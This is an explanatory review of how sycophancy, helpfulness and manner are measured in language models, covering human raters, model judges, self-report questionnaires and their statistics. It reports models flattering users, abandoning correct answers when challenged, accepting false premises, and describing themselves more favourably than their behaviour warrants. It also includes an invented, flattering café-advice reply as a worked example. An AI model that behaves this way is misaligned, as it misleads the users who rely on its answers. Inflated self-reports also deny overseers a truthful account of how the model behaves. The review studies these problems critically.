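# Measuring sycophancy and helpfulness in language models: human raters, model judges and self-report

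## The traits and the ways of measuring them

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ in manner as well as ability. Some flatter their users, some hedge, some volunteer opinions and some keep strictly to the question. To measure such traits, developers and researchers can ask the model about itself, have people rate its answers, have another model rate them, or count features of the text. Human raters are slow and expensive, so much of the research examines whether a questionnaire or a second model could replace them, and for which traits. An invented exchange shows why these methods may disagree.

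A user writes that she is about to put her savings into a café with an old school friend. Her sister insists on a written contract. The user thinks that asking for one would insult him, and she wants to know how to get her sister to drop the subject. The assistant replies:

> It makes sense that you want to protect such an old friendship, and trusting people is a real strength. You could tell your sister that you have heard her worry, that you have thought it through, and that you would like her support now. Some people do prefer to have things in writing, and every partnership is different. I'm not a lawyer, so please check any legal questions with a professional. Would you like me to draft a message to her?

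The user may well call this response helpful, because she asked for a way to handle her sister and got one, with the offer of a draft. An outsider could call it sycophantic, because it praises her trust and never tells her that her sister has a point. If the model were given a questionnaire item on whether it stays balanced with people who want reassurance, it might answer yes, and the sentence about having things in writing would be some support for that.

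### Two senses of sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating users more than the truth or their interests warrant. Researchers have defined it more precisely in two ways.

One concerns beliefs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use the word for answers that match what the user believes at the expense of what is true. They ran four tests on five assistants of the time, GPT-4 and Claude 2 among them:

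- They asked for feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution, then asked again with a remark that the user liked or disliked it.
- They challenged answers, including correct ones, by saying that the answer seemed wrong and asking whether the assistant was sure.
- They had the user venture a hesitant opinion about a factual question.
- They credited a famous poem to the wrong poet and checked whether the analysis repeated the error.

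Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions where the user challenged it. A wrong hint from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in LLaMA 2. Those models are long out of date, but the definition is still in use. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) calls it popular, but notes that dictionaries add insincerity and self-interest, which are hard to detect in a text.

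Three of these tests need a known right answer, while the feedback test needs only a baseline, which is what the same assistant writes when it has no hint of the user's taste. There is neither a right answer nor a baseline to check the café answer against. The assistant would have been sycophantic in Sharma and colleagues' sense if the user had added that without a contract she could lose only the money she put in, and the assistant had let that stand. That claim is false for an ordinary partnership in English or American law.

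The other sense of sycophancy is meant for cases with no right answer. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. People want affirmation (positive face) and freedom from imposition (negative face), and social sycophancy is excessive preservation of either. Cheng and colleagues look for five behaviours: validating emotions, endorsing conduct that other people judge wrong, hedging, giving advice that leaves the user's situation unchanged, and accepting a questionable premise. Their framework, ELEPHANT, now has four dimensions, which *Sweet Talkers* (2026) lists as validation, indirectness, framing and moral. The café answer does badly on these terms because it validates, hedges, and assumes that the sister is the problem.

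Cheng and colleagues use human answers as their baseline for "excessive". On real requests for advice, the eight models they tested validated the user's emotions in 76% of answers, against 22% for human advisers, and accepted the user's framing in 90%, against 60%. The study does not treat the human answer as the correct one, so these figures show that models protect face more than people do, but not how much protection is too much. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, criticizes ELEPHANT for counting warmth itself as sycophancy. It tested ELEPHANT on deliberately cold replies written by the language model GPT-5.6-Luna. The replies passed, but most of them failed a separate FIGS scale for calibrated validation. An answer can therefore score low on sycophancy and still be cold and unhelpful.

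Cheng and colleagues also argue that their sense of sycophancy includes the older one, because agreeing with someone's false belief also saves their face. This seems an accurate description of the behaviour but a doubtful explanation of it. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models shift towards a claim in the prompt whether or not it is the user's own, and when a seemingly reliable source contradicts the user, they more often agree with the source. So some apparent flattery may be ordinary updating on the contents of the prompt. The paper also warns that training or editing a model to be less sycophantic could make it less responsive to context in general.

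### Helpfulness and five traits of manner

Later work most often starts from the definition of helpfulness that Askell, Bai and colleagues gave in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at any harmless task, as concisely and efficiently as it can. It also suggests a different approach when the user's is poor, as when someone asks how to build a website in assembly language, which is their example. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) restates this as answering questions, asking relevant follow-up questions and redirecting ill-informed requests, and acknowledges that the definition is loose.

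This looseness makes helpfulness harder to measure. The café answer attempts the task without redirecting the request, so whether it is helpful depends on whether the request was ill-informed, and the user and her sister would disagree about that. Asking which answers people prefer doesn't settle the matter either. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a set in which people had chosen the more helpful of two. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of the choice, but truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, so a preference for an answer can reflect both.

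Helpfulness and sycophancy are evaluative traits, meaning that it is plainly good or bad to have them. Talkativeness is closer to neutral. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides a useful set of traits between these two extremes. It found five factors, or groups of questionnaire items whose scores rise and fall together, in models' descriptions of themselves. This report capitalizes the factors' names to distinguish them from the same words in their ordinary sense.

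| Trait | What the factor covers | What a rater judges in an answer | The café answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapting to the user, structuring answers, engaging | Whether it fits this user's situation or is generic | Fairly high |
| Deference | Keeping to the request, withholding judgement | Whether it defers to the user or offers a judgement of its own | High |
| Boldness | Originality, confidence, having opinions | Whether the approach is original or conventional | Low |
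| Guardedness | Caution, declining ambiguous requests | Whether it holds back from what the user asked | Open to dispute |
| Verbosity | Disclaimers, preambles, offers to continue | Whether it gives more than the user asked for | High for its length |

The middle columns differ in places. For example, the boldness factor includes confidence, while the rater judges only originality, and a model could well have one without the other.

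The café answer is both deferential and sycophantic, but the two traits can occur separately. An assistant that carries out a foolish instruction exactly, without praising it, is deferential but hardly flattering, while one that gushes over a business plan may then volunteer a page of its own ideas. Contreras similarly distinguishes sycophancy, which researchers usually test as agreement with a position the user has stated, from Deference, which extends to treating the user's framing as authoritative whatever it contains. The café answer scores well on responsiveness because it addresses this particular friendship and sister, but the sentences that do so also flatter. Verbosity is different from length, since the answer has only 81 words but spends 23 of them on a disclaimer and an unrequested offer. Raters will disagree about guardedness, because one will see the lawyer sentence as holding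 back and another will say that the assistant did everything the user wanted.

### Four sources of evidence

In self-report, a model answers questionnaire items about its own typical behaviour. For example, it might rate the statement "I give more background than users ask for" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two biases known from human questionnaires can distort the results. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, and researchers guard against it by wording about half the items in the opposite direction. Social desirability bias is a tendency to choose the answer that makes the respondent look good, which reversed wording does not prevent.

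A human rater reads an answer or a conversation and scores it on stated items. The rater can be the user in the conversation or someone else, called an outside rater. In the café case, the user knows how the advice felt and will find out how her sister took it, but unlike an outside rater, she has a stake in having been right about the contract. Both kinds of rater are prone to the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the scores for separate traits. For example, a rater who likes the tone of an answer may give it higher scores for both helpfulness and originality.

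A model judge is a language model prompted to score another model's output on the same kind of items. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether one piece of feedback was more positive than another, and Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label whether each answer showed a behaviour. A judge can score thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few dozen. It may also share tendencies with the model it scores, because developers train both on similar text and towards similar ideals of a good answer.

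Counting words or phrases in an answer doesn't require a rater. In the misattributed-poem test, a program checked whether each answer named the wrong poet and not the right one. A program could also count the words, disclaimers or exclamation marks in the café answer and get the same result every time. Someone still has to decide what the result means. For example, advice to see a professional might be a refusal in one answer and a courtesy in another.

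### Reliability, validity and correlation

Reliability is how consistent a measure is across raters, items or repetitions. Validity is how well it measures the trait it is named after. A word counter, for example, is perfectly reliable but has almost no validity as a measure of helpfulness.

Most comparisons between sources use a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relation. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, from a W. W. Norton psychology textbook, illustrates a correlation of .30 between people's judgements of themselves and other people's judgements of them. If 100 people place themselves in the upper half on a trait, others place 65 of them there too. With no correlation the figure would be 50, and each increase of .10 in the correlation adds five people.

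A correlation also depends on whether researchers compute it across responses or across models. At the response level, each answer contributes a pair of scores. At the model level, researchers average each model's scores and then compare the averages. The two correlations can differ widely. Suppose ten models each answer a question about drug doses and a request for a birthday poem, and all ten are cautious about the drugs and relaxed about the poem. If a person and a model judge both score the drug answers as more cautious, their scores will correlate strongly across the twenty answers, even if they disagree about which model is the most guarded. Conversely, raters who differ a good deal over single answers may still rank the models alike once averaging cancels out their errors. Since a questionnaire describes a model's typical behaviour, the fair test of self-report is at the model level,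 but this makes the sample small. With 25 models, an observed correlation of .30 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.11 to .62.

Researchers usually measure agreement among raters with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or noise. If answers account for a quarter of the variation, the ICC of a single rating is .25. The average of several ratings is more reliable. With k raters, its reliability is k × ICC ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), so four raters raise .25 to .57. Published figures can refer to either a single rating or the average, and a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge the raters. The ICC also drops when the answers are very similar, even if no two raters differ by more than a point. For yes-or-no labels, researchers tend to use kappa,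 which is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Two raters who match on 83% of labels, where chance would give 50%, have a kappa of .66.

Unreliable measures cannot correlate strongly, even when they measure the same thing, because noise in either one drags the figure towards zero. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction, which Contreras applies to language models:

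corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

A questionnaire with a reliability of .90 might correlate at .30 with human ratings that have a reliability of .50. Even if the underlying traits were identical, the expected correlation would be only .67, the square root of .90 × .50. Dividing .30 by .67 gives a corrected correlation of .45, or about 72 people in 100 instead of 65.

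The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates that go into it. If the ratings in this example had a reliability of .25, the corrected figure would be .63. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which is doubtful when both come from language models. Finally, it does not address validity. If a questionnaire and a model judge both give high scores to the same agreeable manner, their scores can correlate strongly even though neither measures whether anyone got help.

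### What people know about themselves, and what others know

Psychologists have compared self-judgements with the judgements of others for decades. David Funder's 1995 realistic accuracy model divides accurate judgement into four steps. *Wrapping It Up*, W. W. Norton's summary of a chapter from Funder's textbook, calls them relevance, availability, detection and utilisation. The person has to do something relevant to the trait, and the judge has to be able to witness it, then notice it and interpret it correctly. Accuracy suffers if any step fails, so it depends on the judge, the person, the amount of information and the trait. Talkativeness is easy to judge because it produces many visible cues. Verbosity in the café example is also easy to judge, because all the cues are in the text. Whether the answer served the user's interests is hard to judge, because the relevant evidence is what happens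 to the café, which someone rating the text cannot see.

Simine Vazire's *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010) examines whether the self or an observer judges better, which Funder's model alone does not settle. Her self-other knowledge asymmetry model predicts that people know their own inner states better than others do, because others cannot see those states. It also predicts that others judge highly evaluative traits better, because people have too much at stake when they judge themselves.

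Vazire tested this on 165 participants. Four friends and up to four strangers also rated each participant, and laboratory tests provided the outside standard. According to WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), participants took an IQ test, joined a group discussion without a leader, and gave a two-minute speech about their own bodies to stern-faced experimenters. Vazire reports in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010) that self-ratings were more accurate than friends' ratings for anxiety and self-esteem, but less accurate for intelligence and creativity. The two did not differ in accuracy for assertiveness and talkativeness, which are visible and fairly neutral.

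Self-ratings of such traits erred in both directions, so vanity does not explain their inaccuracy. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire wrote that they had almost no relation to reality. Friends rated participants more favorably than participants rated themselves, but those whom friends rated highest did tend to score highest on the tests. Inflation that everyone shares does not lower a correlation, which depends on whether people are ranked in the right order.

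The human evidence is mixed. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge* reports a 1996 study in which acquaintances predicted participants' behaviour better than the participants themselves did in nearly every comparison. These included talkativeness and assertiveness, for which Vazire found that self and acquaintances did equally well. Beer and Vazire (2017), in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments*, recorded the daily lives of 87 people over two days and found only modest effects. It is fairly safe to say that observers can predict visible behaviour at least as well as people predict their own, but the size of the observers' advantage is much less certain.

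If models were like people in this respect, self-report would compare well with other measures on verbosity and poorly on helpfulness and sycophancy, but there are reasons to doubt the analogy. People judge themselves from memory and feeling, and Vazire points out that they know their own history. A model given a questionnaire item in a fresh conversation has no record of how it answered other users. What it writes about itself comes from training, and Contreras suggests that the later stages of training may lead a model to describe itself as a helpful assistant without making its behavior match. Models and people may also differ in which traits are neutral and which are evaluative. Caution is a matter of temperament in people, but developers train models to be cautious, so a model may describe itself as careful however it behaves.

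The observers differ too. The friends in Vazire's study had observed the participants for months or years, while a rater who reads a single answer is more like one of the strangers in it. Her study had no equivalent of a model judge, whose standards may come from much the same training as the self-description it would have to check.

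## What questionnaires given to models record

Psychologists often measure personality by asking people how well statements such as "I am the life of the party" describe them. Researchers have given language models the same questionnaires, most often those for the Big Five, a standard set of human traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low). The Big Five do not include helpfulness or sycophancy, but a questionnaire about those would work the same way and be prone to the same errors.

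### How a model answers

The researcher sends the model a statement, a rating scale and an instruction to reply with a number. For example, in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave the statement "I value cooperation over competition" and asked how accurately it described the respondent, from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). A chatbot may reply with a paragraph instead of a number. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used software that restricted open models to the valid options, and they extracted the number from commercial models' replies.

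Researchers usually present each statement in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Chance can still affect the answers, because a model normally picks its words at random according to their probabilities. Meyer and colleagues switched this randomness off, so that each model gave its most probable answer. Other researchers present each statement many times and average the answers, while Serapio-García and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options directly. The choice of method can change the score. If a model gives "4" a probability of 60% and "5" a probability of 40%, its most probable answer is 4, but its average over many repetitions is about 4.4.

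A trait score is the average of the answers to the trait's items. Reverse-keyed items are worded in the opposite direction from the trait, such as "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. On a five-point scale, the researcher subtracts the answers to these items from 6 before averaging.

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports typical questionnaire scores. Over 20 repetitions, GPT-5 averaged 4.27 for agreeableness and 2.11 for neuroticism, against human averages of 3.66 and 3.04. The standard deviations of its scores across repetitions were .16 to .37, compared with .66 to .90 across people. The older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o scored 4.24 and 4.27 for agreeableness, almost the same as GPT-5.

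### The evidence in favour

Serapio-García and colleagues made the most thorough case for such scores. They tested 18 models, from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, and published the peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, in 2025. Each model answered two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity. To get the variation that reliability statistics need, the researchers combined 50 short biographies (one mentions a fondness for remodelling homes) with five wordings of the instruction and five of the answer scale. This gave 1,250 simulated respondents per model, which they put through the usual checks for a new questionnaire:

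- Internal consistency is whether the items for one trait rise and fall together. Its usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, is the formula for the reliability of k raters, with items in place of raters and the average correlation between items in place of the ICC. The reliability figures for Flan-PaLM 62B, which developers had trained to follow instructions, averaged in the mid to high .90s. For the same-sized PaLM model without that training, alpha ranged from −.55 to .67.
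- Convergent validity is whether the two questionnaires agree about the same trait. The average correlation was .90 for GPT-4o, but about zero for the Llama 2 models without instruction training.
- Discriminant validity is whether different traits stay distinct. The researchers required correlations for matching traits to exceed those for mismatched traits by .40 on average. GPT-4o managed .48 and GPT-3.5 Turbo only .28.
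- Criterion validity is whether scores relate to other tests as they do in people. In the larger instruction-trained models, for instance, high agreeableness went with low aggression.

These results show that instruction-trained models do not answer at random. They are much weaker evidence of how one model differs from another, because the 1,250 respondents behind each figure were one model under different prompts. The tests of aggression and creativity were also questionnaires, so a model could pass them by reproducing how agreeable people describe themselves in its training text.

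The discriminant figures also raise a doubt. They imply that the average correlation between scores on mismatched traits, ignoring sign, was about .56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about .42 for GPT-4o, whereas the Big Five are only weakly related in people. This pattern would appear if the prompts made a model describe itself more favourably on every trait at once.

The same researchers could also set the scores through the prompt. They described a character with adjectives such as "talkative" or "silent", at nine levels of intensity, and in 11 of 12 models the requested level correlated with the questionnaire score at .80 or more on average. So questionnaire scores can reflect the character that a prompt asks for. But Serapio-García said in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and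 still behave aggressively in real tasks.

### Format, factor structure and social desirability

Early criticism focused on the format of the questions. People give much the same answers whether the options run from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate" or the other way round. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) found that no tested model gave similar answers in both orders when the options carried index labels. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that rewording the prompt or reordering the options changed scores by statistically significant amounts. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, but the 2026 studies below show that sensitivity to format persists.

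Another criticism is that the items may not measure the same traits in models as in people. People's answers to extraversion items form one cluster, and their answers to neuroticism items form another. Meyer and colleagues cite *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) as evidence that models' answers cluster differently. If the answers to a trait's items don't cluster together, their average has no clear meaning.

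Comparing models with people also requires what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that two respondents with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) shows that a personality test lacked this property across people and models. GPT-5's agreeableness score of 4.27 therefore cannot show that it is more agreeable than the average person, even though both are scored on the same scale.

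Social desirability bias is better documented. Salecha and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many questions they put to a model and found that its answers moved towards the socially preferred end of the scale. GPT-4's answers moved by 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to take an average person past about 88% of the population. Llama 3's moved by 0.98. The bias seemed larger in the more recent models they tested.

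Newer models are still susceptible to socially desirable responding. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented characters with known Big Five profiles and filled in a personality questionnaire twice per character, once told to answer honestly and once told to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to impress moved scores on all five traits in the desirable direction in every model. The shifts were about as large as those in people told to fake.

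Okada and colleagues measure how far an instruction can move a model's scores. Salecha and colleagues come closer to measuring how much a model inflates its answers when nobody asks it to, but with older models. The effect sizes in the two studies are not comparable, because Okada and colleagues divide each shift by how much it varied across characters rather than by the spread among people.

### When a model agrees with opposites

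Researchers often cite high internal consistency as evidence that a questionnaire has found a trait. An invented example with four items about verbosity shows how it can arise without one. Three models answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Item | Keying | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I give more background than users ask for | Forward | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| I add offers and warnings nobody requested | Forward | 5 | 4 | 2 |
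| I keep my answers as short as possible | Reversed | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| I stop once I have answered the question | Reversed | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Model A strongly agrees both that it gives too much background and that it keeps its answers as short as possible. Its answers depend on the scale and not on the statements. If the questionnaire contained only the first two items, answers to them would correlate perfectly across the models, alpha would be 1, and Model A would rank as the most verbose. With only the last two items, alpha would again be 1, but the ranking would be the opposite, because the reverse-scored answers are 1, 2 and 4. With all four items, every model scores exactly 3.

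Meyer and colleagues use the same reasoning to separate trait from bias. In their model, an answer to a forward item is the trait level plus a bias towards one end of the scale, plus noise. For a reversed item the trait counts in the opposite direction, but the bias doesn't. This gives two estimates, in which the reversed answers are the raw ones:

trait = midpoint + ½ × (average of forward answers − average of reversed answers)

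bias = ½ × (average of forward answers + average of reversed answers) − midpoint

Models A and C both have a trait estimate of 3, the midpoint, but their biases are +2 and −1 respectively. A consistently verbose model with no bias would answer 5, 5, 1 and 1.

Fifty-six models, 46 of them open and ten commercial, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, answered the 300-item Big Five questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues had used. In that questionnaire, 40 to 60% of the items for each trait are reversed. In a sample of 20,993 people, average answers to forward and reversed items correlated at −.69 to −.82, as they should, because people who agree that they worry tend to deny that they keep their cool. Across the models, the correlations were positive, from .61 to .81. Five models gave the same number to every item, but without them the correlations were still .55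 to .74.

Under the statistical model's assumptions, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + correlation) ÷ 2. This share was 81–90% for language models and 9–16% for people. Some language models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the bias was not simple acquiescence. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that sycophancy explains it, and they leave the cause open. The bias estimate would not capture social desirability at all, because a language model that agrees with flattering statements and rejects unflattering ones looks just like one with a desirable trait.

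They then added 24 measures of risk-taking, including tasks in which the model chose between gambles. Across all 29 measures, the proportion of reversed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items for models, compared with only −.41 for people. Where all or nearly all items pointed the same way, the models' alpha was .85 to .96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a good scale. Where reversed and unreversed items balanced, consistency fell to about zero, and alpha reached −.52 on one task. The pattern held in all ten ways of prompting they tried, and negated wording did not explain it.

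This is strong evidence against comparing models on one-sided questionnaires. But the 81–90% figure is a share of the differences between models, so it will be high if the models hardly differ on the trait, and the near-identical agreeableness scores of the three GPT models suggest this can happen. The sample also consists mostly of small open models. On an index of bias where the averaged human profile scored .09, open models averaged .48 and commercial models .23. Among the open models, bias fell only slightly with size, and the decrease was not significant. The commercial assistants that most people use are therefore clearly biased, but probably less than the 81–90% figure implies, and the sample included only ten of them, which is too few for a firm estimate.

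Meyer and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Serapio-García and colleagues, who compared one model across many prompts rather than many models under one prompt. A uniform tendency to agree could not have produced the high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues found, since about half the items were reversed. A model may therefore describe different characters consistently even though the differences between models' default scores are mostly bias. Someone choosing between assistants needs a comparison between models, for which the evidence is worse.

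### Stable answers, unstable answers

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, examined how much models' answers to the same questions change. Their test framework, PERSIST, uses the 44-item Big Five questionnaire and 27 items on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Most of the models were open ones with 1 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). The researchers put the questions in 250 orders, reworded each question 100 times, and varied the character the model played.

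Larger models' answers varied less, but even models above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3 on a five-point scale when only the order changed. Letting a model reason before it answered increased the variation, apparently because it produced different justifications on different runs. Rewording added to the variation only in the four largest models. Keeping earlier questions in the conversation made smaller models less consistent and the largest models more consistent.

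Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour. This goes well beyond their evidence because, as they acknowledge, they tested questionnaire answers and not behaviour. If a model answers an item with 4 nine times in ten and 5 the other time, its answers have a standard deviation of .3. Averaging ten such items would reduce this to about .1 if their errors were independent. Question order affects answers only when earlier questions remain in the conversation, so starting a new conversation for each item removes the effect. Rewording is the more serious problem because a researcher always has to choose some wording.

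Other studies disagree on how stable models' self-reports are. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that models' results varied widely when they repeated a test. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing a character hardly changed their self-reports between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation, although observers saw the stronger characters fade. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that profiles from repeated tests are stable enough to help identify which model is answering, though less well across languages than within one. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports fairly stable profiles, more so for personality than for psychiatric symptoms, but leaves open whether they are valid.

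Even perfectly stable scores could reflect a response bias rather than a trait, because a stable bias also produces a stable, recognisable profile. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's response bias was stable in direction and size, at least within similar instruments.

### Attempts at repair

The simplest fix is to balance forward and reversed items, which makes the score fairer but not more informative. In the 56-model study, the balanced scales had almost no consistency left once the bias cancelled out. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items as an easier alternative. They have not tested this, and reversing the scale on every item did not help.

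So far, rewriting items to suit models has not made the answers steadier. Tosato and colleagues changed "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, and the answers varied about as much as they did with the original items. But they had adapted human traits, whereas Contreras's five-factor questionnaire starts from behaviour that models can show.

Neither repair deals with social desirability. Okada and colleagues tried to reduce it with forced choice, in which the respondent compares two statements instead of rating each one. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each statement was on a nine-point scale, and checked the ratings against human norms. They formed 30 pairs of statements on different traits, matched so that the desirability ratings within a pair differed by .03 points on average and .18 at most. The model being tested rated on a seven-point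 scale which statement in each pair was more accurate and by how much.

Forced-choice answers need special scoring. If researchers simply counted choices, each point for agreeableness would take one from another trait, so all models would have the same total and none could score high on every trait. Okada and colleagues instead used a statistical model that estimates, from the whole pattern of comparisons, how well each statement fits the respondent. This allows respondents to differ in their overall level.

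Forced choice reduced the effect of the instruction to make a good impression in all nine models, in most cases from a large shift to a moderate or negligible one, though some models still shifted noticeably. Forced-choice scores matched the characters' assigned profiles somewhat less well than rating-scale scores did, but the correlations mostly stayed above .50. Forced choice was at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because it collected only 30 answers, compared with 60 for the rating scale.

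Forced-choice questions could suit sycophancy, because a model is unlikely to agree that it flatters users. Researchers could ask the model which describes it better, flattery or an equally unattractive fault such as giving vague answers. Okada and colleagues tested only Big Five items on models playing characters, so it is not yet known whether a model's answers to such pairs would be informative when it isn't playing a character.

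Scenario items replace the general statement with a situation and a choice of responses. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) introduced a scenario test called TRAIT, and 60 of Contreras's 300 items are scenarios too. An item might describe the user with the café and have the model choose between helping her to quiet her sister and recommending the contract. This is more concrete than asking the model whether it is balanced, and it doesn't use an agreement scale. But the model can still favour an option for its label or position, as it did in the gambling tasks of Meyer and colleagues, where consistency also collapsed once the risky option was labelled A as often as B. Varying the order of the responses would counter that, but the model could still pick the response that sounds best, which in the café scenario is probably the contract, regardless of what it would have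 written to the user.

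## Outside human raters

Human raters can judge a model's answers to users without relying on its description of itself. But they have their own biases and often disagree about the same answer. Developers have collected helpfulness ratings for years, while a tested rating scale for sycophancy appeared only recently.

### The Social Sycophancy Scale

Rehani and colleagues built their scale for conversations that have no right answer. They used dictionaries and earlier research to identify nine possible facets of sycophancy, including agreement, hedging, insincerity and deference to authority. They then wrote 30 statements to cover these facets, ten of them reverse-scored. Across three studies, 877 people each read one conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on such statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

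The first study, with 291 people, served mainly to shorten the list of items. The researchers looked for items that belonged clearly to a single factor. They dropped the items about sincerity because these did not fit consistently with the others, so the final scale leaves out sincerity, which dictionaries treat as central. They also temporarily set aside the items about disagreement, because the chatbots, which were discussing stressful situations with users, almost never disagreed with them.

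In the second study, another 291 people discussed moral or personal matters with chatbots instructed either to agree with users and flatter them or to challenge their views. The researchers began with the eight best items from the first study and eight others from the original pool, and ended with eight items in three facets. In the sample items below, A is the user. Each pair of figures gives the result from the second study, then the third.

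| Facet | Sample items | Difference between chatbots (d) | Correlation with perceived empathy | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint"; "Questioned A's assumptions" (reversed) | 2.17, 1.36 | .34, .34 | −.01, .02 |
| Obsequiousness | "Showed excessive flattery"; "Appeared eager to please A" | 1.85, 1.26 | .09, −.06 | −.26, −.34 |
| Excitement | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | .46, .50 | .45, .45 | .24, .25 |
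| Whole scale | All eight items | 2.32, 1.57 | .32, .24 | −.08, −.11 |

Here d is the difference between the two chatbots' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. The values 1.36 and 1.26 follow from the published averages and standard deviations. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a d of 2.32 means that about 99% of the flattering chatbot's ratings are above the challenging chatbot's average. For Excitement, about 68% are, and 50% would mean no difference.

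The items were also internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of .86 in the second study and .83 in the third, in which 295 people rated different conversations from the same pool. A factor common to all eight items accounted for 61 to 70% of the variation in total scores. That justifies an overall score, although three facets described the ratings clearly better than one did.

The three-facet model fitted the third study's data acceptably except on the RMSEA, a measure of misfit, which was .11 against a usual limit of .10. Most of the misfit came from the two reversed items, because "disagreed" and "questioned" are so close in meaning. Allowing for their overlap lowered the RMSEA to .08, but the researchers made this adjustment after seeing the data, so it should be confirmed in another sample.

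### From readers' perceptions to differences between models

Readers who found a chatbot more sycophantic also tended to find it more empathetic. This link comes from the Uncritical Agreement and Excitement parts of the scale, while Obsequiousness has no clear relation to empathy. Obsequiousness is associated with lower trust and Excitement with higher trust, so the total score is almost unrelated to trust, and reporting only the total hides both associations.

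The studies cannot establish that flattery makes people trust a chatbot less or that enthusiasm makes them trust it more. Each participant read only one of sixteen conversations, so a correlation across participants mixes differences between conversations with differences between readers. Obsequiousness and trust will correlate negatively if flattering chatbots lose people's trust, but also if suspicious readers see more flattery and trust chatbots less. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having each person rate several conversations.

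The relation between sycophancy and trust may also be nonlinear. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) compared five levels of validation instead of two extremes. Trust and perceived competence followed an inverted U, with the highest ratings at intermediate levels. An ordinary correlation can be close to zero for a relation of that shape, so the small coefficients for the whole scale do not mean that sycophancy has no effect on trust.

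In this design, alpha also can't show whether readers agreed with each other. Suppose half the readers thought the café answer was fawning and marked it high on all eight items, while the other half thought it was merely kind and marked it low on all eight. Alpha would be very high because each reader was consistent across items, even though the two halves disagreed completely about the answer.

For a similar reason, the three facets describe how people perceive chatbots and may not be three ways models differ. Readers can tell enthusiasm from flattery, but if developers' training methods raise both together, the two will form a single dimension across models. To test this, researchers would need to have people rate many models and then analyse each model's average ratings.

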